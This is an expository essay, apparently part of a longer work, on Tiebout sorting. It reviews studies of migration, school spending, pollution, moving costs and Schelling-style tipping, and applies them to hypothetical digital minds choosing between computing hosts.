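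Suppose that town A has better schools than town B and that living there costs $1,000 more a year. A household earning $50,000 would pay up to $500 a year for the better schools, and one earning $100,000 would pay up to $1,500, so the richer household lives in A and the poorer one in B. A household at some income in between would be indifferent, and everyone with a higher income than that lives in A. With many towns, households in the model sort by income, from cheap towns with poor services to expensive towns with good ones.

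In the simplest version of the model, no one in a lower-ranked town earns more than anyone in a higher-ranked one, which isn't true of any real city. Epple and Sieg therefore let households differ in their tastes as well as their incomes, so a poor household that cares a lot about schools can live in the same town as a rich one that cares little. They then look for the mixture of tastes and incomes that makes the model's predictions best match the real pattern of incomes, house prices and services.

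Researchers can use a fitted model of this kind to estimate effects that nobody has observed. In earlier work with Sieg on Los Angeles, Banzhaf and Walsh calculated how each school district's change in air quality between 1990 and 1995 would have affected it if the air everywhere else had stayed the same. About 90% of the districts would have moved up or down in the ranking.

The model assumes that every household lives in the place that suits it best, which is much of what a sceptic would question. If a poor family lives in an expensive town, the model attributes this to a strong taste for good services, even if the family inherited the house. The data can still contradict the model, for example if towns with better services have cheaper housing. But a good fit shows only that sorting could have produced the pattern, and other processes might have produced it too. Melo (2024) makes a similar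 complaint in *Decentralized Finance and Local Public Goods*, arguing that a wide range of models can fit the same data, and that models in which everyone chooses optimally rule out in advance the possibility that households end up disappointed.

Melo's own approach assumes less about households. He studied American school districts between 2000 and 2016, using almost 230,000 observations, and calculated each district's "educational return", which is local school spending per pupil minus local taxes per resident. Most districts have similar returns, but a long tail has much higher ones. He suggests that a fatter tail may be a strong signal of sorting.

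This is hard to accept because of how the return is measured. Suppose a district of 10,000 people raises $10 million in tax and spends all of it on 1,000 pupils. It spends $10,000 per pupil and collects $1,000 per resident, so its return is $9,000. With 2,000 pupils and the same budget, its return would be $4,000. A long tail could therefore arise partly because some districts have few children, whether or not anyone moved to get a better deal.

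Thomas Nechyba and Robert Strauss examined individual households' choices in a 1998 study, which Saltz and Capener (2016) describe in *60 Years Later and Still Going Strong*. They used homeowners' tax records from six school districts near Camden, New Jersey, to estimate how each district's features affected the chance that a household lived there. No two districts were more than five miles apart, so a family could plausibly have chosen any of them without changing jobs. Households were more likely to choose districts that spent more per pupil. The researchers picked districts with small minority populations and no racial or ethnic tension, which made the effect of school spending easier to isolate but leaves open how much spending matters where race also affects where people live.

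### People who moved

Georg Grassmueck studied moves between municipalities within 66 Pennsylvania counties from 1995 to 2000. Saltz and Capener report that in all 15 versions of his analysis, people tended to move to places with higher property taxes, and in most versions to places where the local government spent more. This could mean that people will pay for services they want, but towns that were growing for other reasons may also have had to raise taxes to build roads for their new residents. Grassmueck found no sign that school quality affected moves between school districts, although other researchers have.

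In 1992, David Clark and William Hunter studied migration by age. Saltz and Capener call their results mixed. High property taxes were associated with more arrivals aged 25 to 34 and fewer aged 55 or over, which makes sense if the taxes pay for schools. But high spending on schools attracted people in their early twenties and people over 55, who are among the least likely to have children at school. Clark and Hunter estimated 420 effects, one for each of 35 local characteristics on each of 12 age groups. If none of the effects were real, about 21 would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so a few results that fit Tiebout's theory would not be strong evidence for it.

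Keith Dowding, Peter John and Stephen Biggs surveyed about 200 studies of Tiebout's theory in 1994. Saltz and Capener have since reviewed more than 40 others, mainly on migration, and conclude that the theory remains relevant. But the size of the literature is a poor guide to its strength, because many of the studies treat any tax or service that affects migration in the expected direction as support for Tiebout.

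Banzhaf and Walsh tested the narrower prediction that people leave places where the air gets worse and move to places where it improves. American plants that handle large amounts of certain toxic chemicals have had to report their emissions since 1987, and the public first saw the figures in 1989. Banzhaf and Walsh covered urban California with 25,166 circles, each half a mile across, and compared how their populations changed between 1990 and 2000. Earlier researchers had mostly used census tracts and found little movement around hazardous waste sites. But some tracts are so large that moves within them can go undetected, and the Census Bureau draws tract boundaries to group similar people together.

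They looked first at population because changes in average income can be misleading. Suppose a polluted neighbourhood has three households earning $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and a cleaner one has three earning $50,000, $60,000 and $100,000. If the polluted neighbourhood becomes somewhat cleaner and its cheaper housing draws the $50,000 household, its average income rises from $30,000 to $35,000. The other neighbourhood's average also rises, from $70,000 to $80,000, so comparing the two changes reveals little. In the model, relative incomes clearly shift only if the improvement makes the dirtier neighbourhood the cleaner one. Population is a more reliable sign, although it can fall if an improvement attracts rich households that take up more space.

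The results depended heavily on whether each circle or each resident counted equally. The ranges below come from four regressions that controlled for different neighbourhood features.

| Circles near plants that reported emissions | Population change relative to comparison circles, each circle counting equally | The same, weighted by 1990 population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed at the start | 10% to 16% lower | 3% to 5% lower |
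| Newly exposed | 5% to 9% lower | From 2% lower to 1% higher |
| No longer exposed | 5% to 7% higher | About 3% higher |

The middle column counts every circle equally, so the loss of four residents from a circle of 20 matters as much as a 20% loss from a circle of 2,000. The weighted figures better show how the typical resident's neighbourhood changed. The evidence on new exposure is the weakest, because only about 1% of the circles, or roughly 250, were newly exposed, and none of the weighted percentages for them differed reliably from zero. When Banzhaf and Walsh instead matched each circle with four similar ones, new exposure was associated with a fall in population in percentage terms but a rise in the number of residents. They attributed the contradiction to the small number of cases.

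Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a company might close a plant when it expects the neighbourhood to become more residential. Emissions from before 1990 are safer evidence, since later moves cannot have caused them, though old industrial areas may lose people for other reasons. Banzhaf and Walsh partly addressed this by comparing circles within the same school district or zip code, where residents can reach roughly the same jobs, and still found the effects. The effects were smaller when the researchers counted plants regardless of how much each emitted, which suggests that people were reacting to the pollution and not only to a nearby factory.

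Comparing circles within the same school district also limits what the study can show about Tiebout's theory. The circles are not governments, and because they share the same schools, Banzhaf and Walsh deliberately excluded one of the main services that Tiebout thought people chose among. The circles also don't provide clean air in return for a tax. The study supports Tiebout's mechanism, in that people seem to move when local conditions change, but it did not test whether their moves lead any government to provide the right services at the right cost.

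Census counts also don't follow individuals, so they can't show whether people who leave a polluted circle move somewhere cleaner. De Silva, Schiller and colleagues (2024), in *Tiebout Sorting and Toxic Releases*, addressed this with tax records of moves among 3,109 American counties between 2010 and 2014. For each pair of counties, they divided the average income of households that moved from one to the other by the average income of those that stayed. They checked whether this ratio fell in years when the destination had become more polluted relative to the origin county.

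De Silva and colleagues found that people who moved to more polluted places had lower relative incomes, but the size of the effect depends on the method. In a direct comparison, a 10% rise in fine-particle pollution at the destination lowered movers' relative income by about 0.1 percentage points, which could not be reliably distinguished from zero. Because other changes, such as a new factory, might affect both pollution and migration, they then used only the differences in pollution predicted by whether a county had broken federal air-quality limits. The estimated effect rose to about 2.3 percentage points.

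The larger figure is right only if a county's legal status affects who moves there through pollution alone. The researchers controlled for unemployment, the number of manufacturing plants and other factors. Still, counties in breach of the limits had more pollution, as we would expect if pollution caused the breach. In that case, legal status may reflect some of the economic changes the researchers were trying to exclude. The study shows that richer movers tended to choose cleaner counties, but a county may contain many towns, and a household that moves to a cleaner county might be following a job or choosing a particular suburb.

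### Responding, sorting and efficiency

The tests have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in finding that people respond to local conditions. For example, scarce land can explain why a price premium lasts, but not why people leave a polluted neighbourhood. According to Fischel, the economist Robert Inman concluded that the evidence for applying Tiebout's model to real local governments was reasonably strong. That seems fair as a judgement about whether people respond to local conditions.

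People with similar wants may live near each other because of their incomes, clean air or a wish for certain neighbours, so finding them together does not show that they sorted by public services. Even if they did, the outcome is efficient only if governments also offer the right services without waste. A family that leaves a polluted street improves its own life, but its leaving may not prompt anyone to clean up the street. The economists Caroline Hoxby and Jesse Rothstein have disagreed about whether a greater choice of school districts improves schools.

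The same gap would exist for digital minds. If thousands of them left a host after a security failure, an observer could infer that they had noticed the failure and were able to leave, but not that any remaining host offered the rules they wanted at a fair price.

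## The cost of moving

A family that moves house pays for a removal van, loses working time and leaves friends behind. Tiebout conceded that such costs weaken his argument, but he did not work out the effect of falling moving costs. That effect matters for digital minds, which could perhaps change hosts for little more than the price of sending a file. Rhode and Strumpf (2001), in *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting*, added a moving cost to the model and compared its predictions with American records going back to 1850.

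### When a move is worth making

Residents in this version of the model care only about their town's services and taxes. Each town sets the policy that gives its current residents the greatest total utility, which is a number for how well off they are. Residents then get the chance to move, one at a time. A resident whose town has policy G, and whose best alternative has policy G′, moves only if

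U(G′) − U(G) > m

where m is her moving cost in units of utility. She takes policies as she finds them, ignoring the small change that her own arrival will cause.

Suppose two towns have 100 people each. Everyone wants a service level of either 2 or 8, and each person's utility is minus the squared distance between the level she wants and the level she gets. The best service level for a town is then the average of what its residents want. In town A, 60 people want 2 and 40 want 8, so the town sets the level at 4.4. Town B has the opposite mix and sets it at 5.6.

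Someone in A who wants 8 has a utility of −(8 − 4.4)², or −12.96. In B she would have −(8 − 5.6)², or −5.76, so moving gains her 7.2. A resident of B who wants 2 would gain the same by moving to A. Nobody moves if m is 8, but if m is 7, all 80 people in the wrong town want to move, and each move increases the gain for the next person. After the first person leaves A for B, the policies shift to about 4.36 and 5.62, and the next person in A who wants 8 would gain about 7.6 by moving. Once ten people have moved in each direction, the policies are 3.8 and 6.2 and the gain is 14.4. Eventually A sets 2, B sets 8, and everyone has the policy she wants.

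A cut in moving costs can therefore have a large effect or none. In this example, reducing m from 100 to 8 changes nothing, but reducing it from 8 to 7 sorts everyone.

At m = 8, people are also stuck in an arrangement that leaves everyone worse off than they could be. If the 80 people in the wrong town all swapped places at once, each would gain 12.96 for a moving cost of 8, and each of the 120 who stayed would gain 5.76. But the first person to move would gain only 7.2, which is less than the moving cost, so no one has reason to go first. The same problem arises in Stiglitz's overcrowded city.

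Even free movement does not guarantee sorting. If both towns start with 50 people of each kind, both set 5, and nobody has a reason to move between them. Adding an empty third town starts the sorting if, as Rhode and Strumpf assume, anyone considering an empty town expects it to adopt her own ideal. Moving there would raise her utility from −9 to 0, so she goes if m is below 9. If she wants 8, the others who want 8 follow her, leaving A and B to the people who want 2. The first person to move must live there alone until the others arrive, so this sorting depends on how easily anyone can found a new town or host.

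Rhode and Strumpf proved that, under these rules, every move raises the residents' total utility by more than the mover's cost. When the first person leaves A at m = 7, she gains about 7.3 before subtracting her moving cost. The 99 people who stay in A gain a total of about 0.13, because the policy shifts towards what they want on average, and the 100 people already in B lose a total of about 0.06. The result also holds if governments never adjust their policies, so it could apply to a host that ignored its residents' wishes.

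The proof can fail when people move to a place to change it. Suppose 100 minds want 8 and rent from a company that fixes its rules at 6. They transfer together to a host that sets its rules at the average of what its residents want, and whose 20 current residents all want 2. The host's rules move from 2 to 7. If a mind's loss is the squared distance between the rules and what it wants, each newcomer gains 3 (300 in total) and each original resident loses 25 (500 in total). One person moving to a large town could hardly do this much damage, but a large group that transferred quickly might.

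### A century of cheaper moving

The model predicts that as moving gets cheaper, towns will become less alike, or at least no more alike. Rhode and Strumpf tested this on American counties, a sample of municipalities, and all 92 municipalities in the Boston area.

Physical moving costs have fallen. Shipping a ton of household goods one mile cost about 147 cents in 1936 and 58 cents in 1995, both in 1998 dollars. A three-minute phone call from New York to San Francisco cost almost $314 in 1915, also in 1998 dollars, and less than $1 in 1995. Cheaper calls help people who move keep in touch with those they leave behind. Higher wages made each hour of travel more expensive, but travel sped up more than wages rose. Real earnings grew five- to sevenfold from 1860 to 2000, while the journey from New York to Chicago became about 18 times faster.

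The share of Americans aged five or over who had lived in a different county five years earlier also rose, from 11% in 1940 to 19% in 1990. Rhode and Strumpf point out that this is more than enough movement for sorting. If two equal groups start evenly mixed across two regions, and 4% of the population moves each year to join its own group, the groups are completely separated after 12.5 years.

They measured differences in policy by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If counties spend an average of $1,000 per resident on education, a coefficient of 0.66 means a standard deviation of $660, and 0.25 means $250. They measured how separately groups of people live with a dissimilarity index, which runs from 0, when every place has the same mix, to 1, when the groups live entirely apart.

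| What Rhode and Strumpf compared | Earlier figure | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education spending per resident, across counties (variation) | 0.66 in 1890 | 0.25 in 1992 |
| School taxes per resident, across school districts (variation) | 2.09 in 1880 | 0.70 in 1992 |
| Municipal taxes per resident (variation) | 1.74 in 1880 | 0.84 in 1992 |
| Total spending per resident, Boston-area municipalities (variation) | 0.36 in 1906 | 0.27 in 1992 |
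| Black share of the population, across municipalities (dissimilarity) | 0.72 in 1870 | 0.57 in 1990 |
| Votes for president, across counties (dissimilarity) | 0.27 in 1892 | 0.17 in 1988 |

Almost every measure moved in the opposite direction to the prediction. The two-thirds fall in the variation of school taxes is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because most of it happened between 1880 and 1890, when the figure dropped from 2.09 to 0.97 and the number of places in the sample rose from 634 to 968. A change that large in ten years may partly reflect which places had records. From 1890 to 1992 the variation fell by less than a third, and it rose after 1972. County education spending is better evidence because it converged over many decades.

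In the Boston area, education spending varied almost as much in 1992 as in 1906. The only measure that clearly rose there was the separation of black residents from others. The whole increase came from differences between the city and its suburbs, which Rhode and Strumpf attribute to discrimination rather than to different preferences for public services. Nationally, differences within municipalities still accounted for more than four-fifths of the inequality in family incomes in 1989, which means that few towns resembled the uniform communities of the simplest Tiebout model.

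Rhode and Strumpf conclude that other motives have outweighed public services in where people live over the long run, not that services are irrelevant. This fits with how few movers name public services as their main reason for moving.

### Could sorting have happened anyway?

State and federal governments took over much of the funding of local services during this period, so people had less to gain from choosing a town for its budget. Rhode and Strumpf reply that central funding might slow sorting but can't by itself explain why communities became more mixed. That is a good reply for the figures on residents but a weaker one for the figures on spending, because a state grant to poor counties makes their budgets more like those of rich ones even if nobody moves.

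Their own data suggest that grants caused much of the convergence in education spending. Between 1932 and 1992, the variation in that spending across counties fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.25, while the variation in local governments' own tax collections barely changed, from 0.47 to 0.50. Local tax choices had stopped converging by the 1930s, but they didn't diverge much either, even as travel and phone calls kept getting cheaper.

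Americans' preferences may also have become more alike. If people everywhere came to want similar schools, towns would converge even if everyone lived exactly where they wished. To avoid this problem, Rhode and Strumpf compared 65 large metropolitan areas in 1980 and 1990, which doesn't require preferences to stay the same for a century. Municipalities differed more where commuting cost more, the opposite of what the model predicts. Rhode and Strumpf mention this in a footnote and give no figures, so it is hard to know how strong the evidence is.

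Another objection is that counties are too large to count as Tiebout's communities, and people might sort among the towns inside them. Rhode and Strumpf tested this by splitting the differences among municipalities into a part between counties and a part within them. The part within counties was small and stayed roughly constant, so neighbouring towns do not seem to have grown more different in ways that the county figures leave out.

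Bayer and McMillan (2011), in *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification*, reached a different answer using a model of where households choose to live. They used Census records for one in seven households in the San Francisco Bay Area, which showed the block where each household lived and the block where its main earner worked. From these they estimated how much different households cared about their commute, house, local schools and neighbours. To see the effect of easier travel, they then reduced only the dislike of commuting in the model, left jobs and houses where they were, and calculated where everyone would live.

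In a simulation that halved households' dislike of commuting, the typical college-educated household's share of college-educated neighbours rose by about 11%. It rose by about 7% more in a second simulation that removed the dislike altogether. In the first simulation, black households' share of black neighbours rose by over 9%, and white households' share of white neighbours rose by 2.4%. Separation by income increased less. Commutes became about 50% longer in the first simulation and twice as long in the second, as households lived farther from work to be near people like themselves.

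The simulations and the history can both be right. Cheaper travel may have increased sorting among Americans while other changes, such as the spread of jobs to new places, had a larger opposite effect. But the households in the simulations cared a great deal about who their neighbours were, and the quality of schools that each income group used barely changed, so they were not mainly sorting by public services. Bayer and McMillan also left out the cost of moving house, which they report a reviewer warned tends to exaggerate the effects. Even when they removed both commuting and differences in housing, more than 16% of a typical college-educated household's neighbours had no education beyond high school.

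The two-town example raises a more basic difficulty. If sorting begins only when m drops below some threshold, a century of falling costs might not have lowered m enough, since moving a family across the country has never been close to free. This could explain why sorting did not increase, but it doesn't explain why places became more alike, particularly when more people were moving between counties.

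### Americans now move less

Rhode and Strumpf's figures stop in the early 1990s, and Americans have since become much less likely to move. The annual moving rate fell from close to 20% in the mid-1980s to below 10% by 2019, according to the New York Fed's *Why Do Fewer Renters Expect to Move?* (2026). Census data in *household mobility reaches record low in 2024* (2025) show a higher rate that also fell, from 15.4% of people in 2010 to 11.8% in 2024. About half of those who moved in 2024 stayed in the same county.

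A low moving rate can mean that moving is hard or that sorting has succeeded, because in the model nobody moves once everyone lives where she wants to. The New York Fed's surveys suggest that obstacles are part of the explanation, at least for renters. On average, renters put their chance of moving within three years at 57% in 2014 and 37% in 2026. Most still said they would prefer to own a home if they had the money, but renters had become much less hopeful of ever owning one, and the least hopeful were also the least likely to expect a move.

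A low-rate mortgage can make moving expensive for homeowners. MBA Newslink's *State of the Nation's Housing* attributes a record-low household moving rate of 11.2% in 2024 mainly to owners, many of whom feel "locked in" by loans with rates below today's. Renters surveyed by the New York Fed expected to pay about 3.3% on a mortgage in 2021 and nearly 6.8% by 2024. At those rates, a household that replaced a $300,000 loan with another of the same size would pay about $10,500 more in interest in the first year, however little the physical move cost.

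The full cost of moving can rise even as travel gets cheaper. A host could raise that cost by charging its early residents a low fee that they would lose if they left.

### How long a transfer would take

A digital mind would need no van, but sending it could still take time. Estimates of how much data a human emulation would need range over many orders of magnitude, because they depend on how much biological detail a copy has to preserve. Ten bytes for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would come to one petabyte, or a million gigabytes. That is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so a link that carries 100 gigabits a second would need

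8 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹¹ = 80,000 seconds

which is about 22 hours. A human family would be delighted to move house in 22 hours. But if the mind's friends run 1,000 times faster than a human, they live through about two and a half years in that time. If the mind is switched off during the transfer, it experiences no delay itself, but it arrives to find that its friends have had two and a half years without it.

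| Size of the emulation | Transfer at 100 gigabits a second | Time that passes for companions at 1,000 times human speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 petabytes | 2.2 hours | 3 months |
| 1 petabyte | 22 hours | 2.5 years |
| 10 petabytes | 9 days | 25 years |
| 1,000 petabytes | 2.5 years | 2,500 years |

To shorten the gap, the old host could send a copy while the mind kept running, then switch the mind off briefly and send only what had changed. Sending a final batch of one terabyte would take 80 seconds, or about 22 hours for the fast companions. This works only if the mind changes more slowly than the link can carry the changes. A link of 100 gigabits a second carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would have to alter less than 12.5 megabytes of its own data in each second it experienced. Nobody knows whether a working emulation would stay under that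 limit.

Friends who moved together could all switch off at once and miss nothing of one another's lives. But if 100 of them shared one link, sending them all would take about three months in the outside world. Faster or additional links would shorten the transfer, as would choosing a new host in the same building. These are problems of engineering and expense that a wealthy society of digital minds might solve.

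### What cheap copying leaves in place

Even if transfer were instant, moving could still be risky. The new host's software might represent neurons differently from the old one's, so someone would have to convert the mind to a new format. A bad conversion could lose memories or alter a personality, and a mind might reasonably put up with rules it disliked to avoid a small chance of such changes. A common format would reduce this risk, but a host with many residents might not want to adopt one because it would make leaving easier.

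The old host might also charge a fee to release a mind, or refuse to release it. A mind that leaves a virtual world may lose its home there, its reputation and the company of everyone who stays.

Rhode and Strumpf counted cheap phone calls among the things that made moving easier. Calls would help very fast minds less. A signal through optical fibre takes at least 40 milliseconds to travel from New York to San Francisco and back, which a human hardly notices but a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as a wait of at least 40 seconds. Two such minds on different coasts could exchange letters but not really have a conversation, so moving to a distant host might break their friendship in a way that moving to another city no longer does for humans.

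Suppose, with invented numbers, that transferring a mind costs $100, converting its format costs $900, the departure fee is $1,000, and the mind would pay $4,000 to avoid losing its friends. The full moving cost is $6,000. If the mind expects to stay with the new host for ten years, moving is worthwhile only if the new host is better by more than $600 a year, ignoring interest. Its present host can therefore charge it up to $600 a year more than an equally good rival would. If engineers make the transfer free, the host can still charge up to $590 a year more. New minds that had not yet settled anywhere would have no moving cost, and hosts might compete for them with low fees that they planned to raise later.

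The hope that digital minds would sort themselves because they could move almost for free assumes that their full moving cost would be close to zero, which cheap copying doesn't ensure. It also assumes that minds able to move easily would use that freedom to find the rules and services they wanted. In the United States, cheaper travel was followed by more migration, yet places became more alike, which is a reason not to take this second assumption for granted. The evidence isn't conclusive, since no large population has ever had moving costs near zero, and digital minds might not move mainly for jobs and family, as humans do.

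Low moving costs could still protect minds that never sorted themselves by the rules they preferred. If a rival offers the same service at a fair price, each dollar cut from the cost of moving reduces by a dollar the amount a host can take from a resident before she would be better off leaving.

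## Work, income and neighbours

Even a resident who could move for free might choose where to live because of a salary or the people who live there. Tiebout ruled out salary as a reason by assuming that everyone lives on dividends, which shareholders receive wherever they live. He did not argue for this assumption, but his conclusion depends on it.

In the earlier example, a resident's move to town A instead of the otherwise identical B showed that A's beach was worth at least $200 a year to her, the difference in tax. Now suppose that an employer in A would pay her $5,000 a year more than she could earn in B. If y is her income, v is the value she puts on a town's services and t is the tax, she chooses A when

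y(A) + v(A) − t(A) > y(B) + v(B) − t(B)

So v(A) − v(B) is greater than 200 − 5,000, or −$4,800. Her move now shows only that she would not pay $4,800 a year to avoid the beach, so she might well dislike it. Anyone who knew both salaries could correct for the difference, but A's city manager probably doesn't know what a newcomer could have earned elsewhere.

The assumption is more realistic within a metropolitan area, where a household can often move to another town without changing jobs. *Reason for Moving* (Ihrke 2014) reports that, among Americans who moved in 2012–13, 10.5% of those who stayed in the same county gave a job-related reason, compared with 47.5% of those who moved 500 miles or more to another county. If jobs were the only thing keeping people from sorting by public services, services should matter most in short moves.

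### Reasons people give for moving

Most households don't seem to move mainly for public services. Rhode and Strumpf looked at the American Housing Survey, which covers more than 50,000 homes. Among households that had moved in the previous year, about 5% gave public services, including schools, as their main reason. Roughly half gave work, family or friends. The pattern was similar for moves within metropolitan areas.

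In more recent surveys, the most common reasons for moving concern the home itself. Housing accounted for 48.0% of moves in Ihrke's figures, family for 30.3% and work for 19.4%. By 2022 housing had fallen to 41.6% and family to 26.5%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Change in Marital Status Became More Common Reason for Moving* (2023), which leaves about 16% for work. The answer closest to Tiebout's motive, wanting a better neighbourhood or less crime, accounted for 4.7%. But Seiler's *MBA Chart of the Week Nov. 17* reports that in the 2021 American Housing Survey, 15.6% of the reasons for leaving a previous home concerned a more desirable neighbourhood. A gap that large probably comes more from how the two surveys ask the question than from any real change.

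All these surveys record why people moved, but Tiebout's theory is about which place they chose. If a woman marries and then picks a suburb for its schools, her move counts as a family move. The Census Bureau also puts marriage, divorce and setting up a household under "family", so its figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted to live near relatives.

Demographia's *Main Reason for Choosing Neighborhood* reports why Americans chose their neighbourhood, using answers from the 2001 American Housing Survey weighted to match the national mix of owners and renters. The most common main reason was the house itself, at 20.5%. Being near work was the main reason for 17.9%, being near friends or relatives for 14.2%, good schools for 7.4% and other public services for 1.0%.

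Even this question can understate the importance of services. A couple might rule out every district with bad schools, choose the shortest commute among the rest, and name the commute as their main reason. So the surveys are compatible with the evidence that school spending affects house prices. People care about services but rarely choose where to live based on services alone.

### Remote work since 2020

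For most workers, the closest equivalent to dividend income is a job they can do from any home with an internet connection. Remote work spread quickly in 2020. If jobs had been preventing people from living where they liked, where people have moved since then should show what they preferred.

Work now seems to be a less common reason for moving. Among customers of the removal company United Van Lines, the share of job-related moves fell from 37.03% in 2020 to 25.92% in 2025, according to the property news site GlobeSt (2026). Family became the leading reason because work declined, although GlobeSt presents the change as a turn towards family. The share who moved to be closer to family rose only from 28.83% to 29.13%. One company's customers may differ from other movers, but in the American Housing Survey new jobs and transfers also fell, from 7.5% of reasons in 2019 to 6.4% in 2021.

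Remote work might also lead people to stay where they are, because fewer of them now have to move when they take a new job, as the demographer William Frey says in NewsNation's *Americans moving at lowest rate in decades*. He adds that couples with two incomes find it harder to relocate. One partner's remote job doesn't free a couple to move if the other has to be in an office, whereas the dividend income Tiebout assumes would free them both.

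It is unclear whether Americans are moving more or less than they were. Duren's *America is staying put* reports that Bank of America found relocations had fallen by more than half since 2021, and that people who did move often chose a nearby city that suited their budget and way of life. The study did not explain the fall. But CRE Daily's *Household Moves Surge To Highest Level Since 2019* cites census data showing 12.3 million household moves in 2025, up 12.1% in a year.

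These figures suggest that work now ties fewer people to a place, but they are not evidence that people with remote jobs choose where to live mainly for its public services. A proper test of Tiebout's assumption, which none of these figures provides, would follow the same workers before and after their jobs became remote and compare public services in the places they left with those in the places they chose.

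### Where a digital mind could work

Digital minds that paid for their own hosting would need an income, and they might be able to earn it from almost any host. A mind that answered questions from human customers could live on either coast of the United States, because an extra 40 milliseconds would make no difference to them. No such workers exist, so this is inference, but some of the limits on where they could work follow from the speed of signals.

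The delay would matter to a fast mind with fast colleagues, because they could hardly hold a conversation from opposite coasts. If their hosts were 50 kilometres apart, however, a signal's round trip through optical fibre would take about half a millisecond. Minds running at 1,000 times human speed would experience this as half a second, which is awkward but bearable. A fast mind could then choose among the hosts in one city without changing jobs, as a commuter can choose among suburbs, but a host in another city would be too far away.

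Some employers might tie minds to a host more closely than that. A company with valuable secrets might insist that its workers run only on machines it controls, because whoever controls the hardware might be able to read what is in a mind. The employer would then also be the host, as in a company town, and a mind that left would lose both its home and its job. If it earned $20,000 a year there and could earn only $12,000 elsewhere, it would put up with worse rules unless escaping them was worth more than $8,000 a year to it. Tiebout's assumption could therefore hold better for some digital minds than for American workers, and much worse for others.

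### Neighbours who can also leave

Tiebout noted only briefly, in a footnote, that people want to associate with "nice" people, and said that they would come closer to getting what they want if they had more communities to choose from. He treated neighbours as one more feature of a town, like its beach. Unlike a beach, however, neighbours can leave, and may do so because of who else has arrived or left.

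In models published from 1969 onwards, the economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can end up living apart even though none of them wants to. Suppose ten green and ten blue households share a neighbourhood. All the greens are happy with an even mix, but they differ in how small a minority they would accept being in. One green household leaves for a job in another city, and a blue household buys its home. Of the nine greens who remain, the least tolerant wants the neighbourhood to be at least 50% green, the next at least 45%, and so on down to 10%.

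The neighbourhood is now 45% green, so the household that wants 50% moves out. If another blue household replaces it, the green share falls to 40%, and the household that wants 45% leaves. This continues until no green households are left. Eight of the nine green households would have accepted being in a minority, and the last to leave would have stayed if one other green household had.

The example depends on blue households buying every home. If greens had bought a few, the departures would have stopped. Schelling's result shows that mild preferences can separate people, but it doesn't establish that they explain any particular case, since discrimination can produce the same pattern. The result complicates Tiebout's argument because a town can lose a whole group of residents without changing its services. In that case, their departure is not a judgement on the schools or the police.

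### Two platforms with unlimited room

Schelling had physical neighbourhoods in mind. *Tiebout Meets Schelling Online* (Lynham and Neary, 2023) presents a model closer to software hosts. Two groups of people choose between two online platforms, and everyone agrees that one platform is better. Each person can be on only one platform at a time. Both platforms have unlimited room, whereas Tiebout's towns can fill up and leave people with their second choice.

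People in this model enjoy the company of their own group and dislike that of the other. Let s be the number of people from someone's own group on her platform, including herself, and o the number from the other group. Her payoff is

γ(s − 1) − δo on the better platform

(1 − γ)(s − 1) − δo on the worse one

Here γ, between ½ and 1, is the value she gets from each fellow member on the better platform, and δ is how much she dislikes each outsider's presence. Nobody gets anything from an empty platform, however good it is, because quality matters only by making company more enjoyable.

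In Lynham and Neary's example, one group has 17 members with a γ of 0.84, the other has 13 with a γ of 0.95, and δ is 0.45 for everyone. If all 30 use the better platform, each of the 17 gets 16 × 0.84 − 13 × 0.45, or 7.59. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| Arrangement | Payoff to each of the 17 | Payoff to each of the 13 | Does anyone gain by moving alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
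| Everyone on the better platform | 7.59 | 3.75 | No |
| Everyone on the worse platform | −3.29 | −7.05 | Yes |
| The 17 on the better, the 13 on the worse | 13.44 | 0.60 | No |
| The 13 on the better, the 17 on the worse | 2.56 | 11.40 | No |

Everyone can settle together on the better platform because anyone who left would be alone, with a payoff of zero. They can't all settle on the worse one, because their own group's company is worth too little there to make up for the other group's presence, and they would be better off alone. The two separated arrangements are stable whatever the numbers, since anyone who switched would leave her own group to join one she dislikes.

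Where people settle can depend on who moves first. Suppose five members of a group of 13 and five members of a group of 17 are on the better platform, and the rest are on the worse one. Everyone would prefer the better platform. If the rest of the smaller group move there first, the five from the larger group leave, and the larger group ends up together on the worse platform. If the rest of the larger group move first, the smaller group ends up on the worse platform instead. If members of the two groups take turns moving, everyone can settle on the better platform.

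In Schelling's neighbourhood, the proportion of greens decided who left. Here the absolute numbers matter too. Suppose that two of the larger group's 17 members and four of the smaller group's 13 are on the better platform. A member of the larger group gets −0.96 there and would get −1.65 on the worse platform, so she stays. If the numbers rise to five and ten, her group's share is still 33%, but she now gets −1.14 and would get 0.57 on the worse platform, so she leaves. She also leaves if the numbers are seven and twelve, even though her group's share is then 37%. This happens because each member of the smaller group who joins the better platform has left the worse one, which makes the worse one more attractive to her.

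Growth can also break up a mixed platform. If the larger group grew from 17 to 26 and nothing else changed, each of the 13 would get −0.3 on the shared platform and would rather be alone.

Lynham and Neary predict which stable arrangement will last by assuming that people sometimes choose the wrong platform, and that they make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff. As mistakes become very rare, the population spends nearly all its time in one arrangement. With these numbers, that arrangement puts the group of 17 on the better platform and the group of 13 on the worse one. It also has the highest total payoff, 236 compared with 178 when everyone shares the better platform, but the smaller group would much prefer to share. The theory gives no estimate of how long the population would take to get there, which could be a very long time.

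Lynham and Neary conclude that the way to get the groups to mix is to improve the better platform, because improving the worse one never brings them together on it. They also claim that raising γ for the group on the worse platform is at least as effective as cutting δ by the same percentage. Their own example is an exception, since a 30% cut in δ makes sharing the better platform the long-run outcome, but a 30% rise in the smaller group's γ does not. The larger group's γ, at 0.84, is still slightly too low. This difference matters for virtual worlds because software that filtered out unwelcome neighbours would act on δ.

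Lynham and Neary say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested their predictions about tipping. They mention some cases that fit the general idea, including the move of many young Americans from Myspace to Facebook and of academics from Twitter to Mastodon. They also mention EconSpark, a forum meant to be a more civil alternative to a notorious gossip site for economists. A user of the gossip site later described EconSpark as dead, with a handful of posts in a week. People may have stayed away from EconSpark because their colleagues did, but they may also have preferred gossip.

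### Staying where one's friends are

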